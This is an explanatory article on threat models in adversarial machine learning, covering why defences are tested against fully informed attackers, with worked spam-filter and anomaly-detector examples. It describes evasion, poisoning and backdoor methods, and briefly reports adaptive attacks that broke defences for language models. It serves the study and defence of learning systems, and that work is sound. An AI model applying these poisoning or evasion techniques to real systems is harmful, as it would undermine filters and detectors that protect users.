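# Why machine-learning defences are tested against attackers with inside knowledge

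## What does a threat model say about the attacker's knowledge?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Researchers usually judge a defence by assuming that the attacker, even an outsider, knows what normally only the system's builders know: how the system learns, its internal structure, how the defence works, and often the system's training data. They assume this even though no email company gives its spam filter to spammers. The practice comes from cryptography, where it is more than a century old.

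### A spam filter and its parts

Suppose an email provider collects a training set of a few thousand messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate. The filter works on numbers, so a program turns each message into a list of them, called features. In a simple filter, each feature is the count of one word. The model is a formula that takes the features and returns a verdict. In *SoK* (2016), an early survey of the field, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues write the model as h_θ(x), where x stands for the features and θ for the parameters, the adjustable numbers in the formula. In most models, these numbers are called weights. The architecture is the formula's structure before the weights are filled in, such as how many layers a neural network has and how they connect. The learning algorithm uses the training set to look for weights that reduce the gap between the model's verdicts and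 the human labels. After training, the weights usually stay fixed while the filter judges new mail.

The simplest such filter adds up a score:

score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and blocks the message if the score is above zero. Say "prize" has weight 3 and "meeting" has weight −1. A message with one "prize" and no other weighted word scores 3 and lands in the spam folder. Add "meeting" four times and the score drops to −1, so the message gets through.

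Many attacks depend on gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers that gives, for each quantity going into a calculation, how fast the result changes when that quantity changes a little. Training a neural network uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights to adjust them so that the error falls. *Security and Privacy of AI* (Cavallaro and De Cristofaro, 2023) explains that an attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the input to find which change to the input would increase the error most. In the toy filter, the gradient of the score with respect to the word counts is the list of weights, so an attacker who can read the weights knows at once which words to add and how many, whereas others have to guess.

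*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018), a history of the field, describes how real spammers guessed. They misspelled "bad" words and padded their messages with "good" ones picked at random from a vocabulary. In 2005 they moved the text into attached images. Filter designers responded by checking for signatures of known spam images and using software that reads text in pictures, so spammers covered the images in random noise. These spammer tactics are all forms of evasion, which changes the input to a model that has already been trained. An input deliberately changed to make the model get it wrong is called an adversarial example. The term became famous after 2014 through image-recognition networks, but Biggio and Roli date the first adversarial examples against linear spam filters, like the toy one above, to 2004.

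With images, researchers usually require the change to be small. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the standard form, in which a changed input x′ counts if the model misclassifies it and its distance from the original x is at most some small number ε. With spam, the size of the change matters less than whether the message is still readable and still sells something.

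Poisoning happens earlier and changes the data the model learns from, for instance by adding spam labelled "legitimate" to the training set. A filter that keeps learning from incoming mail is an obvious target, and Papernot and colleagues report that such attacks were already common in spam detection. In a backdoor attack, which is one kind of poisoning, the attacker adds training examples that contain a particular pattern, and the trained model behaves normally until that pattern appears in an input.

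### The three parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker that a defence is claimed to withstand. Carlini and colleagues use this three-part division, as do Biggio and Roli. Papernot and colleagues instead count information among the capabilities, while the taxonomy from the US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

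Biggio and Roli start their threat model with the attacker's goal. A spammer who wants to get one advertisement through a filter, while the filter otherwise works normally, is attempting an integrity violation. Someone who makes the filter block so much ordinary mail that its users give up on it has attacked availability. A third kind of attacker tries to get private information about the users or the system by reverse-engineering the model. The goal can also be narrow (one particular person's mailbox) or broad (anybody's).

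The attacker's capabilities are what the attacker can change and by how much. The main divide is between attackers who can alter the training data and attackers who can alter only the inputs to the finished model. Other limits are specific to the application. For example, a virus writer can add harmless instructions to a program to confuse a detector, but the program must still work as a virus.

Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If a defence claims to withstand changes to an image up to a Euclidean (straight-line) distance of 1.5, an attack that needs a distance of 3 has not broken it. An attack that uses a different measure of change hasn't broken it either, although it may show that the defence is of little practical use. Likewise, if a filter's designers promise safety only against people who have never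 seen its weights, an attack by someone who has seen them does not refute that promise. Designers can therefore make a weak defence look strong by assuming that the attacker knows little, so the knowledge clause deserves a closer reading than the other two.

### What the attacker may know

Biggio and Roli list four things an attacker may know: the training data D, the set of features X, the learning algorithm f (including the model's architecture and the quantity minimised in training), and the trained parameters w. For each, the attacker may have the real thing or only a substitute. Labels such as "white-box" and "black-box" describe how much of the real information the attacker has.

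| Attacker | Training data | Features | Learning algorithm | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge, "white-box" | known | known | known | known |
| Limited knowledge, "gray-box", with surrogate data | similar data | known | known | estimated |
| Limited knowledge, "gray-box", with a surrogate learner | similar data | known | substitute | estimated |
| "Zero knowledge", "black-box" | similar data | partly known | substitute | estimated |

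In the spam case, the attacker in the second row knows that the filter is linear and counts words, but has neither the provider's mail collection nor the filter's weights. This attacker collects spam and ordinary mail from elsewhere, perhaps sends some of it through the real filter to see how it is classified, and trains their own filter, called a surrogate model. The attacker can read the surrogate's weights, and its weak points may resemble those of the target. The attacker in the third row does not know what kind of learning algorithm the provider used, and picks one for the surrogate.

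Biggio and Roli object to the word "zero" in the bottom row's name because anyone who attacks a system knows what it is for. If a network tells animals apart, for example, the attacker can infer that it learned from pictures of animals and that its features are pixels. They also point out that some malware detectors judge a program by watching it run. Adding code that never executes doesn't affect such a detector, so the attacker has to find out at least which kind of features it uses.

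Labels for the most knowledgeable attackers are also inconsistent. For Carlini and colleagues, white-box access means complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. Papernot and colleagues apply "white box" to an attacker with some information about the model or its training data, and Cavallaro and De Cristofaro define "perfect knowledge" in nearly the same words. Read literally, these two definitions would cover a spammer who has learned only that the filter is linear. A list of what the attacker has is therefore a better guide than the label.

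### Two meanings of "zero-knowledge"

Biggio and Roli's four items describe the model and do not list the defence separately, which has caused a good deal of confusion.

Many defences are an extra component. A provider might leave its spam filter alone and add a second program, a detector, that looks for doctored messages. An attacker could then know the filter down to the last weight and have no idea that the detector exists. When Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors of this kind for images, they ranked attackers by what they knew of the detector:

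- The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detection scheme and its parameters.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows which scheme is in use and how its builders trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
- The zero-knowledge attacker prepares adversarial examples against the unprotected model and does not know that there is a detector.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review that repeats this scheme, says that the zero-knowledge attacker has the classifier's parameters. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro use the same term for an attacker who knows nothing about the model and can only feed it inputs and observe the outputs. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) adds to the confusion by using "black-box" for an attacker who is unaware of the defence. *Adversarial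 Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) is clearer because it uses two scales: white, gray and black box for knowledge of the model, and perfect, limited and zero for knowledge of the detector.

An attacker with black-box access can send inputs and see outputs, and may also know what defence is in place. An unaware attacker does not know that there is a defence, or does not know how it works, but may still have the model's weights. An unaware attacker cannot mount an adaptive attack, which is one designed or tuned against the particular defence.

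Testing a defence against an attacker who is unaware of it is very different from testing it against one who knows about it. Carlini and colleagues consider stopping an unaware attacker a bare minimum that doesn't indicate how well a defence will hold up later. Carlini and Wagner had included that attacker only to show that some detectors failed even there. Other researchers then cited their paper to justify testing against no stronger attacker. The 2019 guide, which Carlini co-wrote, records that he and Wagner regret not making their purpose explicit.

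### Kerckhoffs, Shannon and open design

The rule that a designer should expect the enemy to know the design is older than computers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second, now famous, is that the system must not need secrecy and must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. The third is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

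Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the material part of a system (its tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices), not the key. He objected to the French army's code dictionary because too many people had to carry it. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. He required this only of a system that many commanders would use indefinitely, and allowed that a few people exchanging letters for a short while could manage with much less. The modern version drops that limit. Petitcolas (2023), in the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, writes that security must lie only in the choice of keys and that designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. The opposite is security through obscurity, which depends on the attacker not knowing how the system works.

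In a cipher, the algorithm and the key are easy to tell apart. In a simple substitution cipher, the algorithm is the rule "replace every letter by its partner in a table", and the key is the particular table. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (Shannon, 1949) defines a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, each with a probability that the sender will choose it. The sender picks one, Tᵢ, and turns the message M into the cryptogram E = TᵢM. Shannon assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used", which means the whole family and all the probabilities, but not the index i. In general, the rightful receiver's only advantage over the enemy is knowing i, so a system with only one transformation provides no secrecy.

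Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the cipher system, partly to keep the mathematics manageable, though he also thought this realistic in the long run. If the enemy may be unsure which type of cipher is in use, he suggested treating the choice of type as part of the key. A cipher can still be weak when its key is secret. Simple substitution has 26! possible tables, a 27-digit number, but Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of an intercepted English message are enough to determine which table was used.

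Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, applied the idea to computers under the name "open design", one of eight principles for building protection mechanisms. The mechanism should depend on the possession of keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, and never on the ignorance of potential attackers. More than forty years later, Levchenko (2017) was still showing the page to computer-security students in *Principles*, a set of lecture slides. In a footnote on that page, which people quote less often, Saltzer and Schroeder noted that open design was not universally accepted, especially among those used to military security. Even the dissenters agreed that a mechanism should not rely on ignorance, but they wanted to keep the design secret anyway to make break-ins harder.

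Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning almost unchanged. Their threat models let a defender keep a small amount of information secret, but they regard it as unreasonable to assume that the defence algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker has only black-box access. A fully informed attacker therefore knows everything except the secrets that the defence explicitly declares. The analogy with ciphers is inexact. A spam filter's learning algorithm, and its detector if it has one, correspond well enough to a cipher's algorithm, but no part of the filter corresponds as clearly to the key.

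### Insider knowledge and the insider threat

Insider knowledge is information an attacker is assumed to have, whoever the attacker is and however the information got out. It differs from an insider threat, which is a person with authorised access who can often change the system as well as know about it. Assuming insider knowledge therefore doesn't require assuming a traitor. Kerckhoffs said that one need not suspect the loyalty of clerks and junior staff to see the danger of relying on a secret, because a secret that passes through enough hands is at risk anyway.

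The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder distinguishes permission to read from permission to write. A spammer who has obtained a copy of the filter can read it and work out which words to add to his message, but he still has to send the message through the same filter as everyone else. An employee of the provider with write access can instead change the weights or put the spammer's address on a list of trusted senders. Carlini and colleagues rule out of scope attackers with this kind of access, who flip bits in a network's weights, corrupt the data pipeline or plant a backdoor, because no defence against adversarial examples could stop them.

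Insiders and outsiders therefore call for different defences. Two other principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's eight help against an employee. Every user and program should have only the privileges the job requires, and a sensitive action should, where possible, require two keys held by different people. A spam filter could block every message that a fully informed spammer can write and still offer no protection against an administrator. An insider may also know very little about the model. A contractor who labels mail for the training set may never see the weights or the architecture, yet is better placed to poison the filter than an outsider who has studied both.

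## Why test a defence against the best-informed attacker?

The case for crediting an outsider with insider knowledge rests on five claims:

1. Attackers sooner or later learn how a defence works.
2. They choose their attack after the designers have chosen the defence, and can fit it to that defence.
3. To call a defence robust is to say that no attack within the threat model works, so a single success refutes it.
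4. A defence that stops a well-informed attacker also stops a badly informed one.
5. A deliberate search for the worst input finds rare failures that random testing misses.

The first two claims describe what usually happens, and they have exceptions. The fourth is nearly a logical truth, but only if "attacker" means the best possible attacker, which no test includes.

### Designs get out

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), an early analysis of attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors, assumes that attackers know the learning algorithm and calls this standard security practice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), a later survey from an overlapping group, makes the same assumption and cites Kerckhoffs's principle. Sometimes the algorithm is already public. For example, anyone can download the source code of SpamBayes,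 a spam filter the group attacked.

The claim is weaker for other parts of the design. Barreno and colleagues accept that designers may be able to hide which features a system uses if it runs in only a few places. Huang and colleagues are more doubtful, because many features are standard for their task (most text filters count words) and an attacker may be able to approximate unusual features with simpler ones. The argument holds even if some designs stay secret, provided designers can't count on secrecy for as long as the system is in use.

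### The attacker moves second

Huang and colleagues describe the contest as a game with a fixed order of play. The defender picks a learning algorithm H. The attacker, possibly knowing H, then picks a procedure for corrupting the training data, the later inputs, or both. The algorithm learns from the resulting data, and the players compare its predictions with the correct answers.

Many tests use attacks that were devised before the defence. Suppose a provider tests its new filter on last year's spam. The spammers wrote those messages before the filter existed, and the designers may have had the same messages in front of them. The test measures the filter's error rate on last year's spam, but next year's spammers can choose the attack that makes the error rate highest. That rate can't be lower than the measured one and may be far higher. Barreno and colleagues warn against rating a learning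 algorithm by its performance under one particular attack, since attackers will devise others that the test did not represent.

A defence can perform far worse against attacks designed for it than its designers' own tests suggest. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored their attacks to each of 12 recent defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

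A defender who can update the system can also respond to an attack. The email provider can retrain its filter on the new spam, and the spammers must then start again. But retraining can help the attacker too. Huang and colleagues studied a detector that looks for floods of traffic on a backbone network. Each week, it relearns what normal traffic looks like from the previous week's traffic, excluding whatever it flagged. Their attacker adds a little junk traffic along the route to be flooded later, then slightly more each week, so that the detector accepts the junk and learns to treat it as normal. When the junk grew by 5% or 15% a week, the detector missed many more floods within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took much longer to have this effect but was harder to notice.

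Attackers also have time to refine their attacks. Carlini and colleagues write that few sensible threat models describe someone who can run 100 steps of a gradient-based search but not 1,000. They want testers to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who takes as long as necessary to find the best attack.

### A claim about every attack

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, because the designers have to show that something does not exist. One working attack is enough to refute them, whereas a thousand failed attacks leave the question open, particularly as attacks often fail through some correctable mistake in how the tester ran them. Refuting them fairly takes a threat model that settles which attacks count, and for defences against small changes to an input, Carlini and colleagues build one into a formula for robustness:

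E_{(x, y) ~ P} [ max_{x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε} L(h_θ(x′), y) ]

As in the previous section, x is an ordinary input, x′ is the attacker's changed version, d(x, x′) is the distance between them and h_θ is the model. The limit ε on this distance is called the perturbation budget. The correct label of x is y, and P is the distribution that x and y come from, such as the provider's daily mail. The loss L grows as the model's verdict on x′ gets worse. The "max" is the highest loss that any x′ within the budget can cause, and E averages it over all the inputs. If L is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of inputs that an attacker could get misclassified.

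The calculation is easy for the toy spam filter from the previous section, which blocks any message that scores above zero. Three spam messages score 1, 2 and 6, and the spammer can add up to three words to each. If no word has a weight below −1, the weight of "meeting", the spammer's best move is to add "meeting" three times. The scores fall to −2, −1 and 3, so the first two messages get through. The filter's ordinary error on these messages is zero, but its expected worst-case loss is two thirds.

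The maximum in that example could be found without searching because the score is a plain sum, but a neural network has no such shortcut. A small colour picture, 32 pixels by 32, is made up of 3,072 numbers. Even if the attacker could only raise or lower each number by a fixed amount or leave it alone, there would be 3³⁰⁷² versions to try, a number with more than 1,400 digits. Carlini and colleagues say that testers could often compute the exact maximum in theory but can rarely do so in practice. An average is much easier because a few hundred or a few thousand sampled inputs give a good estimate.

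So testers search for an x′ with a high loss and hope that it is close to the worst. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, takes a small step in a direction that raises the loss, moves the result back inside the budget if it falls outside, and repeats. The search may stop short of the maximum loss.

The budget also helps the tester tell when the model has gone wrong. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that a search through all possible inputs would require the correct label for each one, and finding that label is the task the model is trained to do. If ε is small enough, x′ has the same correct label as x, so the tester can check the model's answer. However, the search then covers only inputs close to those the tester already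 has, and the model may do worse on others.

The formula has no symbol for what the attacker knows. The maximum is the same whether someone finds the worst x′ by reading the weights, by trial and error or by luck. Designers who claim only that ignorant attackers will fail have to add a model of how an ignorant attacker guesses. Huang and colleagues supplied one when they studied an attacker who wants SpamBayes to block one particular legitimate email. The attacker sends spam containing words that the email is likely to contain, so that the filter learns to treat them as signs of spam. In one experiment, the researchers let the attacker guess each word correctly with a probability of 50%, and averaged the results of 200 attacks. That is a sensible model of partial knowledge, but the researchers chose the 50% figure, so anyone who disputes the result can challenge it.

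### A strong attacker stands in for weaker ones

An attacker who has a model's weights can ignore them, so a well-informed attacker can use every attack available to a badly informed one with the same abilities. The well-informed attacker's best attack is therefore at least as good as the other's. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues hold that robustness to attackers with white-box access implies robustness to attackers with black-box access, but not the reverse.

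Barreno and colleagues analysed a case where the best attack is known exactly. Their detector represents each network event as a point and draws a sphere of fixed radius R around the mean of its training points. It treats points inside the sphere as normal and points outside as suspicious. To keep up with changing traffic, it adds new points it judges normal to its training data and recomputes the mean, which moves the sphere.

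In this poisoning attack, the attacker tries to move the sphere until it contains G, a point outside the sphere that represents the intended intrusion. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker's only limitation is being unable to alter old data. The attacker knows the algorithm, the features and the position of the mean at every moment, and sends every new point that the detector receives.

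The best place for a new point is where the line from the mean to G crosses the surface of the sphere. The detector would reject a point further out, and any other point in the sphere would move the mean less towards G. The attacker should also send only one point before each retraining. In a single batch, every point would lie within one radius of the old mean, so the mean would move less than one radius however large the batch was.

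Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, give a short proof of how far this gets the attacker. If the detector starts with N clean points, the first attack point is one of N + 1 and moves the mean by R/(N + 1). The second moves it by R/(N + 2), and so on, each a little less than the one before because the pile of old data keeps growing. After i attack points, the sphere has moved D radii, where

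D = 1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + … + 1/(N + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/N).

Turned round, this gives the bound in Barreno and colleagues' paper:

i ≥ N(e^D − 1).

If the intrusion lies two radii from the mean, the sphere has to move one radius to reach it, so D = 1. With 1,000 clean points, that takes at least 1,000 × (2.718 − 1), or about 1,718 attack points. Moving the sphere two radii takes about 6,389 points, and three radii about 19,086.

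The bound also holds for attackers who know less. All the proof assumes about the attack points is that the detector rejects any that are more than R from the current mean. No accepted point can therefore move the mean towards G by more than the amounts in the sum, whoever sent it. An attacker who doesn't know where the mean is will put some points too far out, where the detector rejects them, and others off the line, where they help less. Even with lucky guesses, such an attacker needs at least 1,718 points.

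A change to the detector can weaken its protection even if the attacker learns nothing new. Kloft and Laskov object that a detector that keeps all its old points adapts more and more slowly to genuine changes in traffic, which defeats the purpose of retraining it. They examine detectors that keep a fixed number n of points and drop an old one for each new one. In the simplest version, each attack point moves the mean by R/n, with no slowing down, so after i attack points the mean has moved D = i/n radii. With n = 1,000, moving the sphere three radii takes 3,000 points instead of 19,086.

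Kloft and Laskov restore some protection by assuming that the attacker sends only a fraction ν of the new points. The rest is ordinary traffic, centred where it always was, which keeps pulling the mean back. Under the paper's update rule, the average displacement levels off at ν/(1 − ν) radii, so an attacker who controls a tenth of the traffic can move the sphere about a ninth of a radius on average, however long the attack lasts. This version assumes that the detector accepts every ordinary point even after the sphere has moved, which Kloft and Laskov call artificial and later drop. Their attacker knows the model perfectly throughout. A defence can therefore still work against a fully informed attacker if it relies on something other than the attacker's ignorance, such as a limit on how much of the traffic the attacker controls.

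### One attack program is not the best attacker

The reasoning about larger and smaller collections of attacks concerns the best attack in each, but a tester has only particular programs, run with particular settings. Uesato and colleagues write L for the true value of the worst-case formula and L̂ for the value a given attack program reaches. L̂ cannot exceed L, because the program finds some x′ within the budget and the maximum over all such inputs is at least as bad. They call the difference L − L̂ the model's obscurity to that attack. When obscurity is high, many inputs fool the model, but the program fails to find them.

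Ordinary test error can be too high or too low as an estimate of the true error rate. Apart from sampling error, an error rate measured with an attack program can only be too low, which makes the defence look better than it is. Weaker attacks exaggerate the defence's strength more.

Giving a tester complete information doesn't guarantee a strong test. A defence may stop an attack that reads the model's weights and still fail against one that sees only its outputs. Carlini and colleagues treat such a result as a warning that the first attack isn't working properly, often because of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless without removing the harmful inputs. Nasr and colleagues also consider gradient-based attacks on language models still unreliable, and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text, which don't need access to the weights.

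Since no single attack is strongest against every model, Carlini and colleagues recommend running several different kinds of attack and counting an input as a success for the attacker if any of them works on it. Suppose one attack gets spam messages 1 to 40 out of 100 past a filter and another gets messages 31 to 70 past it. Each has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who can try both gets 70 messages through, so the reported rate should be 70%.

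A proof avoids the problem because it covers attacks that nobody has thought of, as the bound on the sphere shows. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available. But when they wrote in 2019, verifying even modestly sized neural networks often took too much computation, and the proofs generally covered only a specific set of inputs, with no guarantee for new ones.

### Failures that random testing misses

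Worst-case testing is also useful where nobody is attacking. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails, at random, once in a billion trials. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the second system's fault, so the tester would almost certainly be unable to tell the two systems apart. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester would need about three billion trials.

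Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) state in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that it takes at least 1/p random trials to be confident that a failure rate is below p. If a carmaker decides that one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, it has to drive at least 100 million test miles before it can be reasonably confident that the car is worth releasing.

They then measured how much a deliberate search helps to find failures, using two kinds of agent trained in simulators. One drove a car round randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell. The search used records from training, because early versions of an agent fail much more often than the finished one and, the researchers assumed, in related ways. They trained a second model on those early failures to predict which starting conditions are dangerous.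 They then drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions and ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted risk.

| Median over five agents | Random testing | Deliberate search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: episodes until a failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: episodes until a failure | 110,000 | 33 |

The median saving per agent was a factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. In the median case, random testing took an average of 77 hours to find one fall, while the search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The training had used about 300,000 episodes, and even that many random tests would have had slightly less than a 95% chance of finding a single fall by the median humanoid agent.

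The researchers also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This often took much less effort than random testing, but it found no failures in one humanoid agent, which had learned to cope with those conditions but still fell from other starting positions. Replaying old failures can miss the ones that remain, just as testing a filter on last year's spam can miss the spam that gets through now.

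A search that looks for failures finds them far more often than ordinary use would, so its raw failure rate is a poor measure of everyday risk. The researchers corrected for this by giving less weight to failures from situations that the search had favoured. They needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to estimate the humanoid's true failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence. The method depends on the finished agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures, so the predictor may overlook an entirely new kind of failure.

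These searches used only situations that could arise in normal use, so every failure they found could have happened without an attacker. Tests with adversarial examples support a weaker conclusion. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary tries and fails to break a system, that is strong evidence that chance won't break it either. But if the adversary succeeds with a carefully calculated pattern of noise, that pattern might never occur by accident.

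Carlini and colleagues give another reason for worst-case testing, unrelated to safety. It can reveal differences between models and people that ordinary accuracy scores don't. On some image-recognition tasks, models match or beat people on ordinary pictures, yet an adversary can often reduce the models' accuracy to that of random guessing or below with changes that would not mislead a person. Some adversarial examples do appear to fool people who have little time to look, but the difference is still large enough to suggest that models reach their decisions in a fundamentally different way.

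### When the assumption is too pessimistic

The case for preparing for the worst is not conclusive, because some defences make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Carlini and colleagues concede that where attacks are very unlikely and an error under attack is not especially harmful, any loss of ordinary accuracy may be unacceptable. If an email provider's new filter resists every known trick but loses one real message in fifty, users will soon complain.

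Huang and colleagues raise a different objection, that assuming an attacker knows the algorithm, the features and all the data "may be overly pessimistic" if no real attacker could know that much. An attacker with all this knowledge can rebuild the trained model exactly and design the best possible attack on it. Huang and colleagues still assume that attackers know the learning algorithm. For everything else, they advise designers to ask what a realistic attacker could find out, and then to measure how much each piece of knowledge helps them.

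Huang and colleagues compared three attackers on the backbone network. The uninformed attacker added junk traffic at random. The locally informed attacker could see the current traffic on the link where the junk entered the network. The globally informed attacker knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible, but they included it to find the limits of the attack. Even without knowing future traffic, the locally informed attacker increased the share of floods that the detector missed from 3.67% to 28% by raising average traffic by 10%.

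Against the spam filter SpamBayes, extra knowledge mostly reduced the number of words an attacker needed. An attacker who knew only the victim's language could send messages containing that language's entire dictionary. After learning from them, the filter would block so much legitimate mail that the victim would probably turn it off. An attacker who also knew which words people commonly use in email could do at least as much damage with a shorter list.

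Huang and colleagues are most willing to assume that an attacker doesn't know the training data, because organisations often protect their users' data separately from the learning system. But they tell designers to consider how an attacker might still learn about it. A spammer, for instance, can supply some of a filter's training data by sending it spam.

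## Why assume that the attacker knows the training data?

Researchers largely agree that attackers will find out which learning algorithm a system uses, but agree much less about whether they will know the training data. An email provider can publish the design of its spam filter and still keep the training messages private, which it has good reason to do because they are other people's mail. But an attacker can often collect similar messages elsewhere.

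The question matters most for poisoning and privacy. A spammer who wants to evade a finished filter wants the training data only to work out the filter's weights. A poisoner has to predict how adding poisoned messages to the training data will change the filter, which depends on the other messages in it. In privacy research, the aim is to protect the training records, yet researchers routinely assume that the attacker already has all but one of them.

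### What a secret training set is worth

Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2006 that it was unclear how much designers gain by keeping the training set secret. Attackers usually know something about the data already. A spammer, for example, knows what spam looks like and also receives ordinary mail, and so knows part of what a spam filter's training set contains.

Keeping the training data secret also has drawbacks. If each organisation trains an intrusion detector on its own traffic, outsiders can't easily tell what the detector has learned. But the detector has little data to learn from, and it can't learn about a new kind of intrusion until one reaches that organisation. A detector trained for everybody adapts faster, but an attacker who gets hold of one copy can test an intrusion on it and know that it will pass wherever the same detector is running. Barreno and colleagues also speculated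 that a defender could exploit the attacker's uncertainty by tricking the attacker into believing that the training set lacked a certain intrusion, and then watching for anyone who tried it.

Huang and colleagues were more willing to assume that the data stays private, but they still allowed for attackers who know a lot about it. In their example, someone who can eavesdrop on a network while a traffic detector is learning has the detector's training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) give the same example in *The security of machine learning* and add that they would rather err by overestimating attackers than by underestimating them.

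How much an attacker can know depends on the system. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) contrasts a malware detector with a program that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit. The prediction program may learn entirely from public sources, which the attacker can also read. The malware detector may learn from private samples, or from samples too scarce for an attacker to find enough to train a decent imitation.

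*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) assumes that the attacker knows the training data, though it calls this "generally, an unrealistic assumption". The target is a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The attacker adds one mislabelled example to the training set and aims to place it where it raises the classifier's error most. The attacker starts from a genuine example with its label flipped, retrains the classifier, computes which small shift of the added example would raise the error most, makes that shift, and repeats until the error stops rising. Each round retrains on the real training set plus the added example, so the attacker needs the real set.

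Biggio and colleagues defend the assumption on two grounds. First, an attacker without the real data could run the same procedure on surrogate data from the same kind of source. Second, an attack that uses the real data gives a worst-case analysis of what such an attacker could do. This analysis may miss the true worst case, because the attack's search can stop at a point that is better only than nearby points, and a cleverer attack might do more damage.

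### What a spammer gains from knowing more

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless by controlling 1% of its training messages, even without having read any of the others.

SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. It then combines the scores of a message's words and uses two thresholds to classify the message as legitimate, unsure or spam. The dictionary attack described in the previous section raises the spam scores of ordinary words.

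The attack changes the scores of rare words most. Suppose a word has appeared in two legitimate messages and no spam. After ten attack messages that contain it, ten of the twelve messages with that word are spam, so it looks like a strong sign of spam. If a word has appeared in 400 legitimate messages, the same attack barely changes its score. Any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in a future message, but Huang and colleagues point out that most messages contain several rare words. An attacker who poisons thousands of them will therefore affect most messages.

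In 2010, Barreno and colleagues measured the damage on inboxes of about 1,000 training messages, of which the attacker supplied 1%, or about ten. The table shows how the filter classified legitimate mail.

| Words in the attack messages | Legitimate | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| An English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| 90,000 common words from Usenet, an online discussion network | 47% | 29% | 24% |
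| Every possible word (an ideal attack) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The Usenet list did more harm than the dictionary because it included the slang and misspellings that people use. So general knowledge of how people write helped the attacker, and no provider can keep that knowledge secret.

For the focused attack, which targets a single future email, the researchers varied the share of that email's words that the attacker guessed correctly. They ran each version of the attack with and without a defence called RONI ("reject on negative impact"). RONI trains the filter with and without each new message and tests both filters on messages with known labels. If the new message causes substantially more mistakes, RONI leaves it out of the training set.

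| Share of the target's words guessed | Target still judged legitimate, no defence | Target still judged legitimate, with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

Without a defence, knowing more of the email's words helped the attacker a great deal up to about half of them, and very little after that. An attacker who could guess half the words kept the email out of the "legitimate" category nearly as often as one who had read the whole email, although the better-informed attacker more often got it marked as spam rather than "unsure".

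RONI rejected every dictionary-attack message, and the filter again classified 95% of legitimate mail correctly. It did much worse against the focused attack, because messages aimed at a single future email have little effect on how the filter classifies the test set. It caught 7% of the attack messages when the attacker guessed a tenth of the words and 25% when the attacker guessed them all. An attacker who knew more was easier to catch because messages containing more of the right words also caused more errors on other mail, but the attack still usually worked.

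RONI also made training about a hundred times slower in these experiments, and the researchers warn that it may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam.

None of these attackers needed the training set. In the focused attack, the attacker benefited from knowing about an email that had not yet arrived. Keeping the filter's training messages secret would not have hindered either attack.

### Poisoning a traffic detector

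The network detector that Huang and colleagues describe depends more closely on its data. It monitors 54 links of the backbone network for floods of traffic. Traffic on the links tends to rise and fall together, so a few patterns account for most of the variation. The detector finds those patterns with a standard method called principal component analysis. It treats traffic that fits the patterns as normal and anything left over as suspicious.

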